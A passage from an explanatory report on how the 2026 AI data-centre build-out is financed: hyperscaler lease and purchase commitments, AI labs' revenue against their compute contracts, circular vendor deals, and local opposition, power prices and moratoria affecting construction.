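The Fed counted commitments of this kind at seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. It found more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started, and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees, Lichtenberg reports. These commitments have grown faster than the companies' recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). (Morgan Stanley's forecast of worldwide AI investment through 2028 is also close to $3 trillion, but that is planned spending, not a count of commitments.)

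The Fed did not publish a breakdown by company. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings for dates around the end of June 2026 and got $3.18 trillion.

| Commitment | Amount | Share | Largest amounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leases not yet started | $1.14 trillion | 36% | Microsoft, $329 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | 61% | Alphabet, $707 billion; Nvidia, $279 billion |
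| Guarantees and similar support | $115 billion | 4% | Alphabet, $51 billion; Broadcom, $29 billion; Meta, $28 billion |

The reconstruction is close to the Fed's figures, though nobody outside the Fed can check whether both counted the same contracts. It implies that about 96% of the total is the companies' own leases and orders, and about 4% is guarantees for others. Nvidia's Ohio deal, which came after the period the filings cover, raised the guarantees from $115 billion to $220 billion, or about 7% of the total.

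Some of the commitments have little to do with AI. Alphabet's $707 billion includes contracts for content as well as for supplies and energy. Meta's $28 billion guarantee "for others" is unusual if it mostly covers the Louisiana campus, because Meta will be the only tenant there.

The total leaves out companies with weaker finances. It excludes OpenAI's rent in Ohio and what SB Energy will spend on construction. Three months before the Fed's report, the economist Gomes argued in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (2026) that the Fed needed better data on who would hold the debt and bear the final losses. The new count provides some of that data for the seven companies, but much of the private lending behind them remains hard to trace.

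### Why the maximum is not the expected loss

The Fed's figures are undiscounted, so a dollar due in 2046 counts as much as a dollar due tomorrow. A lease that costs $1 billion a year for 20 years adds $20 billion to the total, although at a 6% discount rate those payments are worth about $11.5 billion today. This is one reason the Fed warns that the figures are "not directly comparable" with debt on a balance sheet, which normally leaves out future interest.

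For guarantees, the total also assumes that everything goes wrong at the worst moment. A better estimate of what a guarantee will cost is:

expected loss = chance of default × amount covered at that time × share not recovered

Suppose there is a 10% chance that Nvidia's tenants in Ohio default when the guarantee has declined to $80 billion, and that new tenants would cover 60% of the loss. The expected loss is then $3.2 billion, about 3% of the maximum, but if the tenants did default, Nvidia would lose $32 billion. And since a fall in AI demand could trigger many guarantees together, the companies can't rely on good results in one place to offset losses in another.

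Unlike the guarantees, most of the leases and purchase contracts are commitments the companies expect to pay in full. They get buildings, chips or electricity in return, so they lose only the amount by which these are worth less than the agreed price. If the $3.07 trillion of leases and purchases turned out to be worth 10% less than that price, the undiscounted loss would be $307 billion, more than the maximum on all the guarantees, including Nvidia's. The main risk to these seven companies as a group is therefore that they have ordered too much for themselves.

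The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, about $1 trillion above the Fed's total. The Bank's figure is larger because it includes debt the companies have already issued, along with leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Adding the seven companies' debt of roughly $800 billion to the Fed's total also gives about $4 trillion, although the Bank may have counted different companies.

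The larger figure is a better measure of everything a company might have to pay, but it isn't a forecast of losses. The Bank of England is more concerned about the links between companies. It calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thinks trouble in one place is becoming more likely to spread. EconoTimes reports that credit spreads have already widened for AI-linked borrowers with low ratings.

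### Short leases, short-lived chips and long debt

Long-term debt spares the borrower from having to find new lenders in a downturn. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) revisits the analyst Advait Arun, who had warned that many data-centre loans would fall due together. Arun now thinks that long bonds such as Meta's have delayed this danger, but that some debts still outlast the income or the chips meant to repay them.

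In Louisiana, the buildings should last as long as the bonds, and Meta's guarantee covers the gap between its four-year leases and the 20 years of debt. The lenders therefore depend mainly on Meta's ability to pay. Without a guarantee, they would depend on what the site was worth to another tenant. The law firm BCLP argues in *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026) that sites with scarce power can keep their value even when the chips need replacing. This is plausible while customers are waiting years for power, but much less so if there is a glut or the building can't support newer racks. Van Nieuwerburgh adds that hyperscalers with too much computing capacity might leave rented buildings first and move the work to ones they own.

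Loans for chips need to be repaid much faster. The table compares the unpaid balance on a $100 loan with what the $100 of chips it paid for might sell for. The loan charges 6% interest and is repaid in equal annual payments.

| End of year | Owed on a five-year loan | Owed on a ten-year loan | Chip value, falling 20% a year | Chip value, falling 35% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $82 | $92 | $80 | $65 |
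| 2 | $63 | $84 | $64 | $42 |
| 3 | $44 | $76 | $51 | $27 |
| 4 | $22 | $67 | $41 | $18 |
| 5 | $0 | $57 | $33 | $12 |

If the chips lose 20% of their value a year, they cover the debt on a five-year loan for almost the whole term. If they lose 35% a year, the debt exceeds their value by $21 for every $100 lent after two years. On the full $34.5 billion loan for Anthropic's TPUs, that shortfall would be about $7 billion, well within the limit on Broadcom's support. With a ten-year loan, the debt exceeds the value of the chips every year at either rate. Five-year terms therefore look reasonable for chips, particularly with a guarantee, but ten-year terms would be reckless unless the lender could rely on other income.

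The mismatch is harder to avoid when a building outlasts its chips. Anthropic's leases in Kentucky run for 20 years, or four sets of chips if each set lasts five years. At Foxconn's prices, each set for 401 megawatts would cost about $13 billion. All four would cost $52 billion, compared with $19 billion of rent. Each replacement set will need new financing, whatever lenders think of AI at the time. If Anthropic couldn't pay for replacements in 2033, it would still owe about $950 million a year for the buildings until the late 2040s.

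## Who pays for the computing: revenue, contracts and circular deals

Anthropic and OpenAI together had about $27 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and they have signed contracts worth more than $1.2 trillion, nearly all for computing. Much of the capacity under construction will pay off only if their revenue grows several-fold. Anthropic's revenue from customers more than covers its computing bill, while OpenAI relies on investors and lenders for about half of its spending.

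### What customers pay the labs

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.56 billion in the second and $1.38 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. It attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding the donation charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15%.

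OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the same quarter, up almost 50% from the second, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. That was down from $2.50 the quarter before, but the loss still grew in dollars. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company is on track to use $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. The two labs' revenue figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

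Businesses provide most of the revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Usage charges, as opposed to subscriptions, made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Roughly 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over a year accounted for 74% of revenue, and the five largest customers for about a quarter. OpenAI started with consumers but now gets most of its revenue from enterprises, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). In August its advertising was bringing in about $1 billion a year.

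Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or cancel with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Spellbook, which makes software for lawyers, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than the company's revenue in a quarter.

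### What the labs have promised their suppliers

Anthropic's commitments come to about $895.4 billion. It has to pay $69.8 billion of that in the twelve months to September 2027 and a total of $447.5 billion before 2031, Sacra reports. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. The total excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

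The best guide to OpenAI's computing commitments is a list of its individual contracts. *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, a Chinese report from September by 鲍 and 张, lists $250 billion for Microsoft's cloud, $138 billion over eight years for Amazon's, and six gigawatts of capacity from Oracle, most of it still in development.

OpenAI plans to spend more than it has contracted for, and its planned spending has grown. In February it told investors it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. By July the figure was $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). A presentation from the same month gave a figure of $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The last figure includes infrastructure as well as computing, so part of the increase may come from a wider definition.

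The labs' contracts make up a large part of their suppliers' backlogs, meaning revenue that customers have contracted for but the suppliers have not yet earned.

| Supplier | Backlog | Known contracts with the labs | Rough share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | $677 billion (September) | OpenAI, $250 billion | 37% |
| Oracle | $638 billion (May) | OpenAI, 6 gigawatts | about half |
| CoreWeave | $104 billion (June) | Anthropic, $6.8 billion | 7% |

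These shares are estimates. Microsoft's share would be lower if OpenAI has already used some of its $250 billion contract, and higher if Anthropic's contract were included. Oracle's share assumes that OpenAI pays $10.7 billion a year per gigawatt for five years, the break-even cost calculated earlier from Foxconn's figures. CoreWeave's share excludes any business with OpenAI. Amazon has contracts worth $138 billion from OpenAI and at least $110 billion from Anthropic, while Google's cloud business has about $121 billion from Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon depend on the same two labs, so a hyperscaler with several large AI customers is less diversified than it looks.

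Backlogs also differ in how firmly they bind the customer. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. About $37.5 billion of payments remain from December 2026 onwards, and Anthropic could avoid all but about $3.75 billion of them by cancelling.

### The revenue growth these contracts require

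Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion in the first year and $377.7 billion over the next three and a quarter years. If its payments rise at a steady rate, they will grow about 26% a year and reach roughly $147 billion in 2030.

Revenue must also cover staff, sales and other costs. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $1.72 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure, and needed about $1.46 to break even, excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges. The table applies these ratios to the payments due in 2030. It assumes 2026 revenue of $53 billion, based on $33.2 billion in the first nine months and a fourth quarter at October's pace, which Sacra estimates at $80 billion a year.

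| Revenue per dollar of committed computing | Revenue needed in 2030 | Growth per year from 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.00 (pays for the computing and nothing else) | $147 billion | 29% |
| $1.46 (breaks even on the adjusted measure) | $215 billion | 42% |
| $1.72 (same ratio as in the third quarter) | $254 billion | 48% |

Anthropic grew by nearly that much in the third quarter. Even if its revenue stayed at October's pace throughout 2027, its total for the year would be 50% higher than in 2026. The company projects revenue of $190–200 billion in 2028, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out*, while growth of 48% a year would give about $116 billion. But growth is slowing, and Anthropic has told investors to expect further slowing. If the extra $150–175 billion of estimated payments also fell due before 2031, on a similar schedule,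 revenue would have to grow by about 60% a year to keep the third quarter's ratio.

Anthropic has a large financial cushion if growth disappoints. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and then raised a record $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Even with no revenue, these funds would together cover about two and a half years of its committed payments if it spent nothing on anything else. An early default is therefore unlikely. But the money comes from investors and lenders, so it gives little indication of whether customers will ever pay enough to justify the capacity.

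OpenAI's plan is much more demanding. According to Stan, revenue in the July presentation rises from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or 77% a year. Steady growth at that rate would bring in about $760 billion over the five years, less than the $856 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure. OpenAI could therefore meet every revenue target and still not cover its computing bill over the period, let alone its other costs. The plan projects negative free cash flow of $278 billion over the same years. To match the computing bill, revenue would have to grow by about 84% a year, to roughly $410 billion in 2030.

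OpenAI has previously grown faster than the 77% a year its plan requires. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and is heading for about $35 billion in 2026. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent sales pace scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, and that results for the quarter were running nearly 20% below internal projections. At 77% a year, revenue would have grown about 10% over those two months. Two flat months prove little, but several more would put the plan well out of reach.

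If OpenAI falls short, other companies will bear much of the loss. Stan explains that OpenAI's projected cash burn fell between May and July even as its computing plan grew, because partners are financing much of the construction. Oracle, for example, is borrowing money and selling shares to build capacity that OpenAI has promised to rent.

### How money can go round in a circle

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab. The lab pays the $10 billion to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company buys $6 billion of chips from the chip maker.

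| Company | Cash in | Cash out | Revenue recorded | What it ends up with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip maker | $6 billion | $10 billion | $6 billion | Shares in the lab |
| Lab | $10 billion | $10 billion | none | Models trained on the computing |
| Cloud company | $10 billion | $6 billion | $10 billion | Chips and $4 billion of cash |

The companies have recorded $16 billion of revenue, and no customer outside the loop has paid anything.

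The problem with a circular deal is that the money originally comes from a company that wants to sell chips. Double counting of revenue is normal in any supply chain. A car maker's sales, for example, include the cost of steel that the steel maker has already counted as revenue, but the money comes from a buyer who wants the car.

Accounting rules make the circular deal look better than it may turn out to be. Buying shares isn't an expense, so the chip maker records its profit on the $6 billion of chips immediately, while any loss on the lab's shares may not appear for years. If the lab finds paying customers, the shares may be worth more than the $10 billion the chip maker paid for them, and both companies gain. If the lab fails, the chip maker has in effect given away $6 billion of chips and $4 billion in cash.

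Circular deals can also mislead the companies involved. A cloud company may borrow to build more because a customer spends $10 billion a year, even though the customer can keep spending only while investments in it continue. The ECB warned in November 2026 that circular financing is making underlying demand hard to gauge and that ownership links between AI companies make their financing opaque.

### The main deals

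In the best-known deal, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but by early 2026 this had shrunk to a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). The stake equals two-thirds of the cash OpenAI expects to use up in 2026. OpenAI is also an early customer for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia has more at risk from its guarantee of leases in Ohio, which could cost it up to $105 billion.

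Anthropic has similar links with several suppliers. Amazon has invested or promised about $33 billion, equal to 30% of the minimum Anthropic must pay it by 2036. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12% and that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. The targets protect Google from funding a failing customer, but Anthropic would lose the money when weak revenue made it hardest to pay for its computing, much of which it has to buy from Google.

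Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic is the closest to the example. Broadcom uses $42 billion of notes to finance the rent that Anthropic pays for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash, so each dollar of rent deferred for five years would become a debt of $1.54. This helps Anthropic pay for chips before they earn enough revenue, but it makes the first years of rent weak evidence of what Anthropic's customers will pay.

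Suppliers also took part in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May. Anthropic says the round included $15 billion that hyperscalers had already committed, as well as investments from the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix.

Some suppliers hold shares in a lab and also guarantee its debts or the resale value of its chips. The Federal Reserve's November report, as 樊志菁 summarises it, warns that these suppliers may be far more exposed to a downturn than their balance-sheet liabilities suggest.

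### When supplier investment is ordinary vendor finance

Companies often help customers pay for their products, a practice called vendor finance. Car makers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers arrange finance for airlines. This is usually harmless when the customer has enough income of its own and the supplier sells mostly to customers it doesn't finance.

Nvidia meets the second condition fairly easily. Its $30 billion stake in OpenAI is about an eighth of the five largest spenders' capital expenditure in one quarter of 2026. Most of that spending came from the companies' own income or from bond investors who don't sell chips. Nvidia's money can therefore account for only a small part of the current boom, although its share is larger once its other investments and guarantees are included.

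Anthropic currently meets the first. In the first nine months of 2026, it had revenue of $33.2 billion, spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure, and generated $6.6 billion of cash from its operations. Hyperscalers supplied less than a quarter of the May funding round. If every supplier had refused to invest, Anthropic could probably have raised the money elsewhere, as its stock-market listing later showed.

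The defence is weaker for OpenAI, whose revenue doesn't cover its present costs. Some of its funding isn't circular, because it comes from investors who sell it nothing, but OpenAI's payments to cloud companies are still well above what its own customers pay it.

Revenue from outside the loop can also depend on investors. Some of the labs' customers are start-ups that build products on the labs' models and may pay for them with venture capital. These payments count as outside sales but could shrink quickly if investors became more cautious.

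Even where the conditions hold today, Nvidia's stake in OpenAI has the same weakness as its guarantee in Ohio. It would lose value just when chip sales were falling, as happened to telecoms equipment makers that had financed their customers in the 1990s. The size of future contracts matters too. Anthropic's revenue comfortably covers its current computing bill, but its committed payments in 2030 will be about twice those of the coming year.

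### Whether cheaper models reduce demand

Better algorithms let a lab do the same work with less computing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan thinks public estimates have typically been too high.

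A training run of 10^26 operations is small by the standards of the build-out. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, Foxconn's one-gigawatt data centre, with its 256,000 GPUs, could finish the run in under five days. At the break-even price of $4.80 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $130 million, compared with the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Final training runs therefore can't justify capacity on this scale. Experiments and work for customers have to account for most of it. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

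Greater efficiency can reduce or increase the total demand for computing, depending on how strongly customers respond to lower prices:

total computing = number of tasks × computing per task

Suppose the computing needed for each task falls by half and the price falls with it. If customers then run 40% more tasks, total computing falls by 30%. If they run three times as many, it rises by 50%. The second case is often called the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

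Recent figures are closer to the second case. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, yet revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Other factors, mainly higher usage, must have added about $6 billion. Lower prices can't explain most of that gain, because they reduced revenue by only a few percent. Better models probably mattered more, since they can do work that earlier ones couldn't do at any price.

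OpenAI cut prices aggressively and its revenue rose by almost half in the same quarter, but it may have won some of those sales from rivals, which would not increase total demand. According to Sacra, in one week of August OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by volume on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, though volume on OpenRouter is a poor guide to spending.

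OpenAI still felt it was very short of computing in September, according to 鲍 and 张. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that supply meets only about 70% of demand. Huang has a commercial interest in describing demand as strong because Nvidia sells the chips, and part of the demand comes from labs spending investors' money.

Revenue can fall short even when every chip is busy, if competition lowers prices faster than costs fall. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to this competition. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and American companies such as Fireworks already rent out access to it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier version of Kimi, so it can serve some of its users without paying Anthropic or OpenAI. Customers can also save money by choosing a smaller model. At Anthropic's list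 prices, a task that reads a million tokens (short pieces of text) and writes 100,000 costs $15 with Fable 5.1, $6 with Opus 5.5 and $3 with Sonnet 5.5.

A customer who switches to an open-weight model still needs chips to run it, so data-centre owners may keep some of the business that the labs lose. But the labs signed the long-term contracts, and a company like Fireworks has no obligation to take over that capacity at the prices the labs agreed to pay.

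## Local opposition and its effect on what gets built

Much of the capacity that AI labs have promised to rent is unfinished, and some doesn't yet have permission to be built. In the United States, that permission increasingly depends on the people who live near the site. Opponents have stopped only a small part of the build-out, but they and the shortage of power have delayed much more. Delay makes a glut less likely, but it can leave a developer paying interest on a building that isn't earning any revenue.

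### How a project gets permission

A developer usually starts by taking an option to buy the land, often under a code name, and asking the local utility how much power it can supply. The project then needs approvals from several bodies.

| Approval | Who normally decides | What opponents can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zoning | City council or county board | Object at hearings, sue, or in some places force a referendum |
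| Water and sewerage | City or water utility | Oppose the supply agreement, or the annexation needed to get one |
| Power connection | Utility and grid operator, with state regulators setting rates | Take part in the regulator's hearings |
| Air permit for generators | State or local environmental agency | Comment on the permit or appeal against it |
| Tax breaks | Council, county or state | Press officials to refuse, or demand a vote |

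Residents have the most power over zoning, because elected officials decide it and their voters live nearby. If the land is already zoned for data centres, the developer may not need a council vote, in which case opponents have to look for another approval to contest. A utility normally can't refuse a customer because neighbours object, but connecting a data centre can take years.

### When data centres raise electricity bills

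Electricity bills are probably the objection that affects the most people, since those who live far from the site pay them too. The two best-known pieces of evidence on bills seem to contradict each other.

PJM operates the grid for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, and Washington, DC. It holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year, and customers cover the cost through their bills. The price jumped from about $29 per megawatt-day to $270 in one auction, then reached caps of $329 and $333 in the next two. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, recalculated the results without present and forecast data centres, and attributed $23.1 billion, or 49%, of the three auctions' total cost to them. That is about $115 a year for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, though businesses, including the data centres, pay part of it.

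The sum is so large because every plant gets the same price. Suppose a grid buys 100,000 megawatts at $100 a day each, and data centres add 5,000 megawatts, which pushes the price to $200. The total cost rises from $10 million a day to $21 million. The data centres pay $1 million of that, and everyone else pays $10 million more than before.

Wiser and colleagues (2025) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, found the opposite pattern when they compared states from 2019 to 2024. A 10% increase in a state's electricity use went with a fall of about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in its average price, adjusted for inflation. Much of a utility's cost is for wires and plants it already has, so selling more electricity spreads that cost over more kilowatt-hours. A utility with $1 billion of fixed costs needs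 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them if it sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, but only 9.1 cents if it sells 11 billion.

Both results can be right. Demand lowers average prices where the grid has spare capacity and new customers pay for their own connections, but raises them where supply is short and one market price applies to everybody. The Berkeley study ends in 2024, before customers began paying PJM's higher prices in June 2025, so it provides little evidence about a grid that is already full. Because data centres usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than households, adding them can also lower a state's average price even if no household pays less.

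Virginia's audit agency, JLARC, found in 2024 that electricity rates had so far divided costs fairly between data centres and other customers. But it estimated that rapid data-centre growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household bill at Dominion, the state's largest utility, by 2040, before inflation. Part of the risk in such a state is that a utility adds capacity for data centres that are never built.

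### Water, noise, fumes and secrecy

The effect of data centres on water supplies depends heavily on the site. Berkeley researchers estimated that US data centres used about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023, around 0.1% of what public water systems supply. JLARC found that 83% of Virginia's data centres used no more water than a large office building, although a few used far more. Evaporative cooling is cheap, but a large campus that relies on it can strain the supply of a small or dry town. Closed-loop systems recirculate water and need much less of it, but they usually use more electricity. Critics quoted in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) argue that even efficient systems can strain local supplies at the scale of a large AI campus.

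Noise affects fewer people, but it can be constant because fans and chillers run day and night. JLARC found that about a third of Virginia's data centres were near homes. It thought local governments could prevent most noise problems by requiring sound studies and keeping data centres further from homes, but these measures don't help people who already live next to one.

Air pollution is a minor problem when generators run only in emergencies. Virginia's data centres emitted about 7% of the nitrogen oxides that their permits allowed, according to JLARC. Pollution is a stronger objection to sites that use gas turbines as their main supply because the grid can't serve them soon enough. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI installed up to 35 turbines without air permits, and the county approved 15 of them in July 2025.

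Residents also object to losing land, sometimes hundreds of acres, to buildings that employ few people once they open. JLARC's staffing figures support the claim about low employment, though a field or a warehouse wouldn't necessarily employ more.

Secrecy makes the other complaints worse. Developers often ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, partly to stop landowners from raising prices and rivals from learning their plans. Residents may then hear about a project only weeks before the vote. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, notes that some states have restricted these agreements.

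### How much opponents have stopped

The largest counts of projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Data Center Watch values the projects at their planned investment. It sells its detailed reports, so it gains from interest in the subject.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
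| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | Stopped | 16 projects, $64 billion |

The first-quarter figures are from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and the second-quarter ones are from TechSpot. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*), counted 16 cancellations in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and the developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Relae's total leaves out delays, so it can't show whether opposition weakened after June.

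The dollar figures overstate the loss. They are the amounts developers planned to spend over many years, and some of the projects might never have found a tenant or a loan. A developer can also take a rejected project to another county. It is often hard to tell whether the neighbours caused a delay or the developer was waiting for power anyway.

Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, counts projects that open late for any reason. It found that more than a quarter of the 110 due in 2025 were delayed, but by February 2026 it had recorded only nine outright cancellations (Axios, 2026, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*). It listed 140 projects for 2026, with 16 gigawatts of demand, and expected 30% to 50% of them to be late because of power constraints, opposition and equipment shortages (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Another analytics firm, Currence, thought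 perhaps half would miss their dates (Denning, 2026, *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*).

Local opposition is slowing the data-centre boom but has not ended it. Supply in the main North American markets rose by 33.7% in the year to mid-2026, according to *CBRE*, Data Center Frontier's summary of the property broker's figures. Another 7,481 megawatts were under construction, also a record.

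### Polls, votes and moratoria

According to Fortune (2026), the number of groups fighting data centres rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, but had grown only to 843 by the second-quarter count. The groups now exist in every state except Hawaii. Polls suggest that many people who haven't joined them also oppose data centres. Denning puts the share of Americans who oppose construction in their area at more than 70%, while TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives a lower figure. In Ohio, 71% of respondents to an October poll by Bowling Green State University favoured a temporary ban on new construction, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

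On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of the votes. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria among the results. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of large developments.

These votes are weaker evidence of national opinion than the score suggests, because measures reach the ballot mostly where opponents have already organised, 21 of the 41 were in Ohio, and nine of the 40 were non-binding. But they matter a good deal to developers in those places. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, which rules out anything close to the size of a modern AI campus. Grove City, also in Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres,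 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

Other places have blocked construction before any developer has applied. Data Center Watch lists an 18-month moratorium in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, that runs through 2031 because of limited water. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause after developers approached its neighbours. Such pauses can spread because when one town blocks data centres, developers become more likely to approach the next.

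States have mostly been more cautious than towns about imposing moratoria. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria early in 2026. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, MultiState reports. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, later launched the first statewide moratorium, which lasts a year and covers new hyperscale sites.

Texas's restrictions affected the most projects. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre that wanted to join the state's main grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Regulators and the grid operator had to stop approving connections until the audit was done (Webb, 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*). It covered up to 300 projects, most of them data centres (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*).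 By 18 November the state's environmental regulators were reviewing data-centre permits again (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). The pause of three or four months was short compared with the usual wait for power, but it showed that even a state known for welcoming the industry could suddenly stop approving projects.

### A defeat in Tucson and a deal in Port Washington

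The developer Beale Infrastructure wanted to build Project Blue, a $3.6 billion campus, on 290 acres of desert outside Tucson, Arizona. In June 2025 the county's supervisors voted three to two to sell and rezone the land. But Beale also wanted city water, which required Tucson to annex the site.

The secrecy hurt Beale's case. County officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, and residents learned from Arizona Luminaria, a local news site, that a county memo had named Amazon's cloud business as the intended user. Beale offered to pay for a pipeline to bring treated wastewater for cooling, but the campus would have used drinking water until the pipeline was ready. Hundreds of people came to public meetings to object. On 6 August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against the annexation.

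Tucson's vote ended the plan that residents had fought, but the developer, Beale, kept pursuing the site. It redesigned the campus to use air cooling, which needs little water, and sought to build it under county rules. State regulators approved a power contract that December. A count of cancellations would list the project as stopped, although the vote's clearest effect was on how the campus would be cooled.

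In Port Washington, Wisconsin, a lakeside city of about 12,000 people, Vantage Data Centers won approval for a campus of nearly a gigawatt for OpenAI and Oracle. Vantage promised to pay for all the power infrastructure for the campus, under a special electricity rate meant to protect other customers. It also chose closed-loop cooling and committed at least $175 million to local infrastructure such as water and sewer lines. The city agreed to repay part of the infrastructure spending from the campus's property taxes, so some of these promises cost Vantage less than they seem to.

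That agreement became the opponents' next target. President Trump had backed the project, and *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America’s first anti-data center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes a city upended by it. In April 2026 residents voted to require public approval for large tax incentives. *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (Krawczyk, 2026) presents the vote as a response to construction that residents didn't want. The concessions had persuaded the council but not most of those who voted, and the next developer who wants a large tax incentive will have to persuade voters directly.

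Beale and Vantage both offered to pay for infrastructure and differed mainly in what they still needed from local officials. Beale needed water controlled by Tucson, which had little reason to share it in a desert. Vantage needed a site, and Port Washington's council could offer a complete one and expected a large increase in its tax base.

### Ireland's rules for a crowded grid

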